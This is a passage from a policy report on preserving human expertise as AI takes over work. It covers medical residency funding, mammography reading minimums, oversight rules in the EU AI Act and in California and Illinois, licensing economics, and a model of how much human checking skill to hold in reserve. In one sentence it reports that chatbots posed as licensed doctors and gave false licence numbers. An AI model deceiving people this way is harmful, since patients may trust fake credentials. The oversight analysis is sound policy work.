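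1.35 × [(1 + r)^0.405 − 1]

Suppose a hospital has 100 residents, 400 beds and a per-resident amount of $130,000, and Medicare patients account for 40% of inpatient days. Its direct payment is $5.2 million. It has 0.25 residents per bed, so Medicare adds 12.8% to its payments for hospital stays. If the payments before the addition are $100 million, the indirect payment is $12.8 million, and the hospital gets a total of $18 million, or $180,000 per resident.

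The indirect payment rises with the price of treatment, even if teaching costs stay the same. *More doctors where they're needed* (Mansell and Schwartzman, 2026) cites an estimate by MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, that the formula pays up to twice what the evidence justifies. Mansell and Schwartzman work for the Niskanen Center, an advocacy group that wants Congress to change the formula.

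#### The cap on funded posts

In 1997 Congress capped the number of residents Medicare would fund at each hospital, after medical organizations warned that the country would soon have too many doctors. Most hospitals' caps equal the number of residents they trained in 1996. In the example, a 101st resident would bring in about $170,000 a year if the hospital were below its cap and nothing if it were at the cap. Hospitals that start training residents later get their own cap after five years, and Congress has since added 1,200 funded posts.

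The predicted surplus of doctors never came, and the government now projects a shortage of 187,000 by 2037. The cap also ties funding to where hospitals trained doctors in the 1990s. Mansell and Schwartzman calculate that the Northeast has 17% of the population but gets 39% of the funding. A government that fixed the number of training posts for lawyers or programmers today would find demand even harder to forecast because of AI.

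### Do the payments create posts?

In *The Economics of Graduate Medical Education*, Chandra, Khullar and Wilensky (2014) apply Becker's theory to hospitals. They argue that residents already bear the full cost of their training by accepting low pay while they learn, so Medicare's direct payments merely transfer money to the hospitals. They suggest forgiving loans or paying tuition for trainees who choose primary care.

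Hospitals' behaviour gives this argument some support. The total number of residents grew by 27% between 2005 and 2015 despite the cap, and by 2023, 73% of teaching hospitals were training at or above their caps. Some go slightly over only to keep every funded post filled while residents are working elsewhere, but that can't explain the largest excesses. The AAMC, which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, reports that members at least 100 residents over their caps were over by an average of 196. These hospitals evidently find the extra residents worth having without Medicare's money, although some get state or other federal funds.

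GAO's *Physician Workforce* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, found that Medicare still funded the large majority of residency posts in 2018. Growth in posts above Medicare's funding cap doesn't show how many of the funded posts would survive without Medicare's money. Smaller hospitals seem to depend on that money more. According to the Niskanen Center, over 80% of large programmes pay for posts above their caps, compared with 23% of small ones.

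Medicare's money does create posts when the government requires hospitals to use it for new ones. In 2011 the government took funded posts that some hospitals had left unfilled and gave them to 58 others, mostly in states with few residents or a shortage of doctors. The 58 hospitals received an average of 13 posts each and had to use at least 75% of them for new positions in primary care or general surgery, so they couldn't claim all the money for residents they already had.

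Hospitals that applied for the posts may have been planning to expand anyway. *Medical Residency Subsidies and Physician Shortages* (McNamara and Pineda-Torres, 2024) accounts for this by using the order in which the government considered applications from different states. It estimates that the hospitals trained 9% more primary care residents, and that the number of primary care doctors in the surrounding counties rose by 5.2%. A simpler comparison gives a 1.9% rise in the number of doctors, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Each extra resident added only about 0.31 of a doctor to the county, which means most of the residents moved away. A local government that paid for such posts would, like Bremen, be training many people for employers elsewhere.

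Hospitals, like employers under England's levy, may need public funding more if AI takes over trainees' work. Graduates would still have to complete a residency to get a licence, but no hospital would have to offer one. By Mansell and Schwartzman's count, a shortage of posts already left more than 9,500 graduates without a residency in 2025.

Since 2023, at least nine states have allowed some doctors who trained and practised abroad to qualify without a US residency. This eases shortages, but it relies on training that another country provided, much as employers who poach workers rely on training that other employers provided.

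Publicly funding residencies doesn't guarantee that doctors learn to work without AI. Medicare doesn't dictate the content of training, so it would pay the same for a resident who interprets scans alone as for one who approves an AI system's interpretations. Minimum reading volumes come closer to specifying what doctors must practise.

### Minimum reading volumes for mammograms

US doctors must read at least 960 mammograms every 24 months to keep interpreting them independently, according to eCFR's *Quality standards*. To qualify, they normally read 240 under supervision within six months. Those who fall below the 960 minimum must read under supervision again, either another 240 or enough to bring their total to 960, whichever is fewer. A doctor who has read 900 therefore needs only 60 more.

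The NHS Breast Screening Programme in England requires each reader to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, more than ten times the US minimum. Most countries set the minimum between 2,000 and 5,000, while most Canadian provinces require 1,000, according to the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs*.

England's 5,000 was originally a matter of expert opinion. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) later examined three years of records for 759 English readers:

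| Mammograms read per year | Women called back for tests | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Share of women called back who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 7.7 | 17.0% |

Readers with more practice raised fewer false alarms but did not find more cancers. Practice may not explain the difference in false alarms, because programmes may give more work to their best readers. The records didn't include readers' years of experience, or cancers that emerged only after screening. The study also left out anyone who had read fewer than 1,000 mammograms in three years, so it can't show the minimum practice readers need. It gives reasonable support for high volumes as a way to spare women needless tests, but little support for 5,000 as the number needed to keep finding cancers that a machine has missed.

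### Better screening with fewer readings

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard method or screening with AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). The AI sorted mammograms into those needing one reader and those needing two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers.

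Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods cleared 98.5% of women who did not have cancer. Cancers that emerged between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results published in 2023 showed that AI had cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

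At these rates, screening 100,000 women with AI would find about 640 cancers instead of 500, while the number appearing between screenings would fall only from 176 to 155. Some of the extra cancers might have been caught at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Even so, it would be hard to justify denying women the better test so that radiologists get more practice.

The trial measured how well radiologists read scans with AI, but not whether they could still read them as well without it. It recruited women in 2021 and 2022, so nearly all its radiologists must have learned to read scans before they had AI. A programme that adopts the same method will eventually rely on radiologists who learned with AI.

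### What happens to the pool of readers

A minimum reading volume can preserve individual skill while the shared pool of expertise shrinks. A screening programme with 200,000 reads a year and a minimum of 5,000 per reader can support at most 40 readers. If AI cuts the work by 44%, to 112,000 reads, the programme can support only 22. Those 22 get as much practice as before, but the other 18, almost half the original group, fall below the minimum and lose the right to read.

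England's programme has little room for such a cut. In the three years covered by the study of reading volumes, two readers each examined the mammograms of about 6.5 million women, or 4.3 million reads a year. That is enough for about 860 people to reach the minimum of 5,000 each, and there were 863 readers. Because the average was so close to the minimum, many were bound to fall short, and 42% of those in the study did. A 44% cut would leave enough reads for about 480 people to reach the minimum.

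Lowering the minimum to 2,800 readings a year would let the smaller programme keep all 40 readers. Going by the English figures, someone reading 2,800 a year calls back about four more women per 1,000 than someone reading 5,000. The extra false alarms would harm those women, though a second reader or the AI might overrule some of them.

Whether 22 readers are enough depends on what the programme needs them for. If the AI failed for a month, each would have to read mammograms at a rate of about 9,100 a year, which some English readers already exceed. The rate would fall to about 4,500 if the programme temporarily used one reader per mammogram. The programme could therefore manage a short failure, provided the readers had the time and could still read well without AI. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that they would still read well.

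A smaller pool of readers may be harder to renew. If readers work for 25 years, a programme with 40 needs eight new ones every five years, and a programme with 22 needs four or five. The smaller programme would have plenty of mammograms for trainees to learn from, but it might struggle to keep a training course going for one person a year. Its few experts would also have to teach, investigate missed cancers and judge whether each new version of the AI was safe to use.

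#### Practice without AI

The US minimum counts every mammogram a doctor interprets, with or without AI. A better rule would require some reads to be unaided. If each of the 22 readers did 500 a year without AI, that would be 11,000 reads, or about 10% of the programme's total. Readers could record their own judgment before seeing the AI's, so the women would still benefit from the AI. This would take extra time, and readers might be less careful if they knew the AI would check them.

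Five hundred ordinary mammograms contain only about four cancers. A reader can see 30 cancers in an afternoon by working through a test set, which is a collection of old mammograms with known outcomes. The set can also include cancers that the AI missed, which a reader might otherwise see only once every few years.

But readers may perform differently when they know they are being tested. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* calls this a "laboratory effect" and notes that test sets contain unusually many cancers and that readers know a mistake will not harm a patient. The programme in England therefore compares readers' results in external quality schemes with their real screening results every year, according to *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*. A programme could also include old mammograms in ordinary sessions without telling readers which ones they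 are.

There is some evidence that test sets measure a real skill. In studies that used them in the United States and Australia, much as in the English records, readers with more practice raised fewer false alarms but didn't clearly find more cancers. This supports using test sets to assess readers, but it doesn't show that practising on them makes anyone better at reading real mammograms, or that test sets could replace the 240 supervised reads a new US reader normally needs.

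The US rule also lets more than one doctor count the same mammogram, so a programme could keep more readers by paying for extra readings. Giving the 18 surplus readers 5,000 readings each would take 90,000 readings, slightly more than the 88,000 that AI had saved. Keeping everyone at the old minimum would therefore use up the entire saving, which is a good reason to consider cheaper kinds of practice.

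### Paying for practice in other fields

Catalini and colleagues want governments to fund "flight simulators for work" in fields such as cybersecurity, emergency response, infrastructure and macro-finance. The simulators would help maintain a "strategic human capital reserve", a group of experts who practise on simulated crises so that they can audit AI systems in a real one. Governments already subsidize training in aviation, medicine and defence, but Catalini and colleagues argue that AI makes simulation necessary in many more fields.

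In their model, a person's long-run stock of experience is

(time on routine work + time on simulated practice) ÷ rate at which experience fades

This formula treats an hour in a simulator as equal to an hour at work, so if AI took over 16 of a junior's 20 weekly hours of routine work, 16 hours of simulation would replace them. But if a simulated hour taught only half as much, the junior would need 32, which would leave little time for the job. Even pilots and reactor operators use simulators more to supplement real work than to replace it.

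Simulation probably works better in fields that have many past cases with known outcomes. Breast screening has millions, and auditing has a long record of frauds. Financial crises are rare and differ from one another, so trainees using a simulator would mostly learn its designers' theory of what causes them. Catalini and colleagues also want governments to fund public records of rare failures, which would help supply realistic cases.

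Unlike a practice floor, a reserve could preserve more experts than current work requires. Catalini and colleagues don't specify how many experts it should have or who would employ them. A reserve would be easiest to run in professions where people have related work between exercises. The 18 radiologists could spend most of their time on other scans, but someone who used to review contracts by hand may have moved to an unrelated job.

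Brookings' *Repaying the inheritance* (July 2026) proposes several changes that would cost governments less. Universities and licensing boards would test people without AI before qualifying them, and would state openly how much of a trainee's work must be unaided. Employers would set aside periods of early-career training without AI. Governments would only buy AI systems for schools and universities that guide students towards an answer instead of supplying it. Brookings argues that companies won't make enough of these systems on their own, because instant answers are more profitable. It also suggests small research funds for slow, risky work that AI-assisted projects might crowd out.

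Brookings says acting now would cost little, but having juniors work for periods without AI would be expensive for employers, who would also risk losing those juniors to rivals. Brookings recognizes that firms may need encouragement and suggests providing it through professional qualifications and government contracts. If every bidder for a public contract had to train juniors this way, the government would cover some of the cost through higher fees, but firms that don't want public work could still refuse.

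Governments could also fund residencies outside medicine. At Medicare's average rates, 30,000 posts in law, auditing and software would cost $5.2 billion a year. The direct payments alone would be $1.6 billion, a better estimate because the indirect payments are for patient care. Zhang's university residencies, which charge tuition, would cost taxpayers less. Under either model, software employers could keep hiring people who hadn't done a residency unless programmers needed a licence.

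Public agencies could provide some of the practice themselves, as the US Department of Veterans Affairs does for doctors. It funds about 11,300 residency posts and decides which specialties it needs. Teaching hospitals send residents there for part of their training, and 50,620 residents trained there in 2022/23. When Congress told it to add up to 1,500 posts, it allocated all of them within eight years. A tax authority could take on junior accountants from private firms for a few months and have them examine accounts without AI. Unlike Medicare, it would control what the trainees practised. The firms would lose the juniors' work for those months but wouldn't have to supervise them.

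## Laws that require a qualified human reviewer

A law can require companies to employ people who already know how to check the AI they use, whereas a residency pays for people to learn how. The European Union's AI Act will require competent human oversight of many AI systems, and several US states reserve certain decisions for licensed professionals.

Suppose a doctor can check an AI system's decision on an insurance claim for $30. On average, the check prevents mistakes that would cost the insurer $10 and the patient $50. The insurer would save $20 a claim by dropping the check, but patients would lose $50. A law that requires the check keeps doctors in this work even when AI alone is cheaper for insurers. But if the check saved patients only $5, the law would make insurers spend $30 to prevent $15 of harm.

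### The EU AI Act

The Act's main duties fall on providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them professionally. If a bank buys a system that scores loan applicants, the company that built it is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Most systems used for contract review and software development fall outside that category, so the Act does little for junior staff in those fields.

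*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission in the amended text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm each match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this double check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

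*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need, but it leaves deployers free to organize their own resources. A bank could appoint a loan officer with 20 years' experience, or it could appoint someone who has taken a short course on the software and argue that this was enough. The Act doesn't define the necessary competence, specify how overseers should acquire it or require them to practice to maintain it.

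Article 4 covers AI systems in general but requires less. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) reduced this to taking measures that support AI literacy, and specified that nobody has to guarantee any individual's level. According to its preamble, a strict duty didn't suit every organization and was a particular burden on smaller ones. AI literacy is also different from the skill needed to check AI output. For example, a loan officer may know that language models invent facts and still fail to recognize an implausible set of accounts.

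The same regulation postponed the oversight duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a delay of a year. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore never have to appoint a competent overseer under the Act.

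Once the duties apply, a provider or deployer that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 amendments extended this rule to somewhat larger firms.

#### Testing whether oversight works

*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticized the draft Act for putting little emphasis on overseers' own responsibilities. The final version describes overseers in more detail, but regulators still have no measure of how well overseers must perform.

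The discussion paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to check whether overseers have been trained and warned about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. This is easy to do, but a bank could tick every box even if its overseers missed most of the errors. Researchers could instead watch overseers at work for a set period and measure how often they catch bad outputs and override them correctly.

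The second method measures what matters, but it takes time and people trained to run such studies. Results from a bank may not apply to a hospital, or even to the same bank after a software update or staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the answers are unclear. That would save money, but a bank that learned to write good answers might avoid the experiment altogether.

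They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it did its best. European standards bodies are working on the problem. The amended Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. The guidelines could explain what evidence of competence a deployer should have, such as recent practice without AI, even though the articles don't mention it.

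### Insurance denials in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) bars health insurers from letting an AI system deny, delay or modify care on the grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional who is competent in the specific clinical issues, can decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

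State law already prevented unlicensed staff from denying care, so the bill protected doctors' existing work from software but created little new demand for them. It also applies mainly to denials, since insurers' ordinary staff can approve requests and the ban on decisions by AI doesn't mention approvals. A doctor who reviews only the requests that the AI recommends denying will rarely see those it wrongly approved, and so gets practice only at finding wrongful denials.

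A denial sent to the treating provider must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Being easy to reach gives reviewers a reason to read the file. The EU Act has no similar rule. Insurers normally have five business days to decide, or 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat, but the bill sets no minimum time for a review.

According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, the director of the Department of Managed Health Care or the Insurance Commissioner can impose administrative penalties, depending on the type of insurer. The relevant section doesn't set an amount. A wilful violation by a health plan is also a crime, and the department must check compliance during its regular on-site surveys. The commissioner's office, the California Department of Insurance, has issued guidance titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms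 and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), but neither regulator seems to have announced a penalty under the AI provisions.

### AI therapy in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, goes further by allowing only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy to the public. They may not let AI engage in any therapeutic communication with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. AI can draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, and it can schedule appointments, handle billing and keep notes. Clients must give written consent before a therapist uses AI with a recorded or transcribed session.

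The state can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and circumstances. News outlets don't seem to have reported any fines so far. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that isn't presented as therapy. A company might therefore try to avoid the Act by calling its chatbot a wellness guide, although it would struggle to claim the exemption if the chatbot behaved like a therapist.

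Seven states now ban AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). California isn't one of them, and its governor vetoed a bill on AI and mental health professionals on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026).

States can also enforce older licensing laws against AI. The Medical Board of California (2026) notes that only a licensed natural person may practise medicine there. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a role-playing site, in May 2026 over chatbots that posed as licensed doctors. Reporters then tried five other sites, and chatbots on all five gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when asked (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*).

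| | EU AI Act | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that needs a person | Overseeing high-risk AI systems | Refusing, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary | Therapy, including all therapeutic conversation |
| Who qualifies | People with the "necessary competence" | Physicians and other licensed professionals competent in the clinical issue | Licensed therapists and others whom the state authorizes |
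| Practice without AI | Not required | Not required | Therapists must talk to clients themselves |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | No amount in the section; wilful violations can be crimes | $10,000 per violation |

### When approval becomes a formality

A required reviewer can approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used a computer system to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system handled routine, low-cost procedures that patients had already received, so it didn't deny anyone care.

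The number of experts a mandate keeps in work depends largely on the time spent on each case, which neither the EU Act nor California's law sets. For example, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but 50,000 hours at ten minutes each. California's requirement to consider the patient's history should rule out one-second reviews, but a regulator would probably need the insurer's computer logs to find such reviews.

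*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls automatic endorsement the main way that teams of people and AI fail. In a Microsoft survey that Lovett cites, 60% of employees trusted AI's output enough not to check it routinely. Most of them presumably had no legal duty to check, and a professional who could lose a licence might be more careful. But an employer that sees review only as a cost of complying with the law will want it done as quickly as possible.

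Regulators could limit how many cases one person may approve in a day. This would be easier to enforce than a minimum review time per case, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. A limit would also keep more reviewers employed. But like the rule on pilots' landings, it would count activity without testing skill.

### What licensing costs

Laws that require a licensed reviewer face an older objection to occupational licensing. Licensing limits who can do a job, so license holders can charge more, and their clients may not get better work.

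The economists Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared workers in occupations that some US states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing raises pay but reduces employment, with an average net loss of about 12% of the value the occupation creates for workers and consumers together. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared areas on either side of state borders and found that licensing reduced the number of workers in an occupation by 17% to 27%.

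Evidence that licensing improves quality is harder to find. Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied an online marketplace for home improvements and found that customers paid attention to prices and reviews but hardly any to licences. Stricter licensing rules were associated with higher prices but not with greater customer satisfaction.

Rules that make nurse practitioners work under a doctor are the nearest precedent for requiring a human to review AI, because one qualified worker has to oversee another who could do the job for less. Kleiner and colleagues found that such restrictions raised the price of a routine child health check by 3% to 16%, with no measurable effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums. Infant deaths are too rare to reveal small differences in the quality of a check-up, but the result suggests that required supervision can raise prices without making care much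 safer.

Defenders of licensing reply that clients often can't judge professional work. A homeowner may not discover unsafe wiring for years, so customer satisfaction is a poor measure of the errors that a licence is supposed to prevent. Their strongest evidence is a study by D. Mark Anderson and colleagues, which found that licensing midwives in early 20th-century America reduced deaths among mothers by about 7%. Training was very uneven at the time, so a similar rule might achieve less today.

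Kleiner and Soltas's own estimates also partly support the defenders of licensing. Consumers valued licensed work more highly, which offset about 80% of the rise in prices. The estimates cover occupations that only some states license, so they may not apply well to medicine or law, where every state requires a licence and mistakes can do more harm.

The case for requiring a licensed AI reviewer is strongest where clients can't see errors and the harm is serious. Insurance denials often meet both conditions. For routine software, a licence would probably cost more than it was worth, because tests and outages reveal many faults.

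### Regulating results instead of staffing

California could let insurers decide how to review claims and fine those that get too many wrong. For example, an independent panel could recheck 1,000 of each insurer's denials a year and fine any insurer with more than 20 mistakes. An insurer couldn't avoid the fine just by having a doctor sign every denial, and one with an accurate AI system wouldn't have to pay doctors for reviews that rarely changed the decision.

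This would protect patients but might not preserve the expertise commons. An insurer could meet the target by having a second AI system check the first, and employ no doctors. The panel would still need experts, but at 30 minutes a case it would provide only 500 hours of work per insurer each year. It would also lose its source of new members if nobody else did such reviews.

A standard could instead require the reviewers themselves to find a certain share of planted errors without AI. Langer and colleagues' experiments would provide some of the evidence for this, although they measure how well people oversee a working system rather than how well they perform without one. Testing reviewers would protect their skill better than setting a target for the insurer, but the insurer would have to pay for reviewers even where they no longer improved its decisions. The choice depends on whether the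 government wants good decisions now or a reserve of people who can work when the AI fails.

### Voluntary credentials

Lovett suggests letting people prove their skill without banning anyone else from the work. A professional body would award one credential for deep knowledge of the field and another for competence with AI, and clients could decide which they were willing to pay for. Holders might have to pass regular assessments without using AI. The credentials should raise prices less than a licence would, because they wouldn't shut out entrants.

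Lovett bases the role of professional bodies on Ostrom's research into communities that looked after fisheries, forests and other shared resources for generations. Ostrom identified eight principles that these arrangements tended to share. Lovett lists them without working out what each would involve, but for a credential in auditing they might look like this:

| Ostrom's principle | Possible form in auditing |
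|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A public register of credential holders |
| Costs in proportion to benefits | Firms that employ more holders contribute more to training |
| Collective choice | Auditors and their employers help to design the assessment |
| Monitoring | Independent examiners retest holders |
| Graduated sanctions | A holder who fails gets a warning and retraining before losing the credential |
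| Conflict resolution | Holders have a quick and cheap way to appeal |
| Right to organize | The government lets the profession run the scheme |
| Nested levels | Local branches supervise practice under a national standard |

The second principle is the hardest to apply, because a voluntary scheme can't make a firm contribute. An accountancy firm could hire credentialed auditors from its rivals and pay nothing towards training them. The credential, like detailed examination grades, might even make poaching easier. Unlike fishing communities, which could often stop outsiders from using their waters, a professional body can't stop a non-member from offering someone a job.

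Clients would also have to value the credential. If holding it costs an auditor £3,000 a year in time and fees, and the auditor bills 1,500 hours, clients need to pay £2 an hour more to cover this. A company worried about fraud might gladly pay this small premium, but it has no reason to pay for the wider safety that independent auditors provide.

Ostrom found that successful arrangements grew out of local experiments, so Lovett wants different professions to try different schemes and copy those that work. Medicine, law and engineering have professional bodies strong enough to try this, while those in technology and financial analysis are weaker. Governments could help by offering competitive grants to professional bodies, and subsidies and tax credits to firms that keep training juniors. Lovett prefers such investment to new regulation, but describes all these ideas as hypotheses that still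 need testing.

### Does a mandate lead anyone to train?

A mandate encourages training mostly by raising what trainees expect to earn later. In the earlier example, a firm spends 100 on training someone and keeps 60 of the benefit, so it loses 40. If the trainee expects to earn only an extra 30 later in their career, they won't take a pay cut of 40 during training to cover that loss, so nobody trains them. If a new law increases demand for reviewers and adds 50 to their later pay, the trainee gains 80 and would accept the cut. The firm then breaks even, although the law gives it no direct incentive to train.

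This works only if the trainee can live on the lower pay or borrow. Even then, the extra pay may not make up for the training. Kleiner and Soltas estimated that higher wages offset only about 60% of what licensing made workers invest in training.

A law that requires qualified reviewers also doesn't guarantee enough places to train them. If California insurers had to employ 500 more physicians to check AI, pay would rise, but hospitals wouldn't necessarily offer more residencies. The insurers would probably recruit doctors who now treat patients, which would reduce the number available for patient care, at least until training places caught up.

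Training takes years, so students must also believe that the mandate will last. The EU postponed its oversight duties by at least a year and relaxed its rule on AI literacy in the same regulation. A student choosing a career in 2026 has some reason to doubt that either rule will be the same in 2036. AI may also become accurate enough that governments no longer see the need for a reviewer.

Illinois's approach is more likely than California's to produce new experts because it keeps people doing the work that beginners learn from. Counsellors authorized to practise under supervision can still learn by talking to clients. California's law preserves the senior doctor's decision, but insurers may let AI do all the preparation. The disadvantage is that Illinois clients lose the cheaper AI service, even if they can't afford a therapist or would have to wait months to see one.

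Lawmakers who want only a human check could require employers to train replacements for their reviewers. If reviewers work for 25 years and training takes three, an insurer with 50 reviewers needs two new ones a year and should have about six trainees at any time, or roughly one for every eight reviewers. Smaller employers could share trainees or pay another firm to take them. Neither the EU Act nor California's law includes such a requirement, so a company can comply with both by hiring reviewers somebody else trained.

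## Setting and testing a minimum level of checking skill

The laws that require a human reviewer don't specify what share of errors the reviewer must be able to catch, and the practice rules for pilots and reactor operators require only a minimum number of landings or shifts. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, the economist Li Gan and Eric Gan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, propose that an employer first decide what share of a particular kind of error its staff must catch if their automated checking tool fails. The employer would then work out how much skill that takes and keep enough of it to last until new training takes effect.

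### Hits, false alarms and d'

A reviewer who flags every contract as faulty will catch every error, so the number of errors caught can't measure skill on its own. Tests of detection therefore record two rates. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, combines them into a sensitivity index called d' ("d-prime"):

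d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. Here is how three reviewers might do on 100 faulty contracts and 100 sound ones:

| Reviewer | Faulty contracts flagged | Sound contracts flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 10 | 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 |
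| Ben | 90 | 40 | 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53 |
| Cal | 60 | 60 | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |

Ben catches more errors than Ana only because he flags more of everything, including correct work. If he raised as few false alarms as she does, he would catch about 60 errors. Cal does no better than random guessing.

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. They are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, and place true but surprising statements next to the errors to identify people who distrust everything.

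### Why a better tool can leave weaker reviewers

In Gan and Gan's model, people and the tool each supply evidence about whether an item is faulty. The model measures evidence as the square of d', because the squares for independent sources add together. Staff with no special training supply 0.25, training adds to that, and the tool supplies 2.25, 6.25 or 16, depending on how good it is. Each period, the organization decides how much practice and training to pay for, weighing the cost against the harm from errors it would otherwise miss.

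A better tool makes extra human skill less valuable while the tool works, so the organization trains less. Suppose training has added 0.48 units of skill, and staff wrongly flag 5% of sound items. By the model's formula, one more unit of skill would raise the share of errors caught from 53% to 64% with the weakest tool, but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with the best. If the tool had failed, the same unit would raise the share from 21% to 37%.

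Gan and Gan simulated three organizations that differ only in their tool. Each has gone a long time without a failure.

| Tool | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

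These results come from a model with invented parameters, and nobody has measured them in a real workplace. Without a tool, staff with no special training would catch about 13% of errors. The organization with the best tool catches up quickly after a failure because it starts retraining immediately and, in this simulation, training takes effect in the next period.

In the model, everyone is careful, and the organization pays for all the harm its errors cause and knows that skill fades. Even though each tool is unavailable a fifth of the time, the organization misses fewer errors overall in the long run with the best tool (8.8%) than with the weakest (15.0%).

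The result depends on people and the tool being substitutes. If only experts can interpret the tool's reports, a better tool could make experts more valuable. The result can also reverse if the tool is weak and the organization tolerates very few false alarms (under about 2.3%).

### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organization that starts training people on the day its tool fails has to manage with the skill it already has until the training takes effect. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes effect after four periods. If they start at the required level of 1, they fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, and so make three of their first four decisions below the standard. To be at 1 for the fourth decision, they must start at

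1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

The power is three because the first decision comes before any skill has faded. If training took eight periods to work, they would need to start at 2.09.

These levels refer to the squared d' that training adds, so 1.372 does not mean 37% more staff. Suppose the standard is catching half of all errors with a 5% false-alarm rate. A team that just meets this standard when the tool fails would catch about 41% of errors by the fourth decision. To still catch 50% by then, it would have to start at about 60%.

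The reserve can be smaller if trainees are already partway through their training. If they add 0.1 in each period, they would exactly replace the loss, so a starting level of 1 would be enough. Checking by hand during the failure may also restore some skill, which the calculation leaves out. The reserve must be larger if people resign, because their skill leaves with them.

### How to test for it

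An employer can measure its reviewers' skill by planting known errors in work that experts have already verified and having the reviewers check it without the AI tool. The test cases should resemble the cases they would face if the tool failed. If the tool is likely to fail because the work has changed, those cases will be unfamiliar, and a test on familiar ones would overstate the reviewers' skill.

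Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures d' with a standard error of about 0.25. For a team that catches half of all errors at a 5% false-alarm rate, the result could easily suggest a catch rate anywhere from 31% to 69%. Using 400 sound cases instead of 100 cuts the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the few false alarms. Even the smaller test would take each reviewer 50 hours at 15 minutes a contract, so a law firm would probably have to use short extracts.

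Another problem with very short tests is that someone may find all the planted errors, and z is infinite for a hit rate of 100%. Peh and colleagues describe a standard correction that adds half a hit to the score and one case to the total, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11. They also recommend combining results from several tests.

To learn how fast skill fades, the employer has to test people again later. If training raised squared d' by 4.0 and 3.6 of that gain remains after six months without practice, people have kept 90% of the skill they gained. If they practised in the meantime, the employer needs records of how much, to separate the skill they lost from the skill they regained. Training records show how long it takes to make a newcomer competent.

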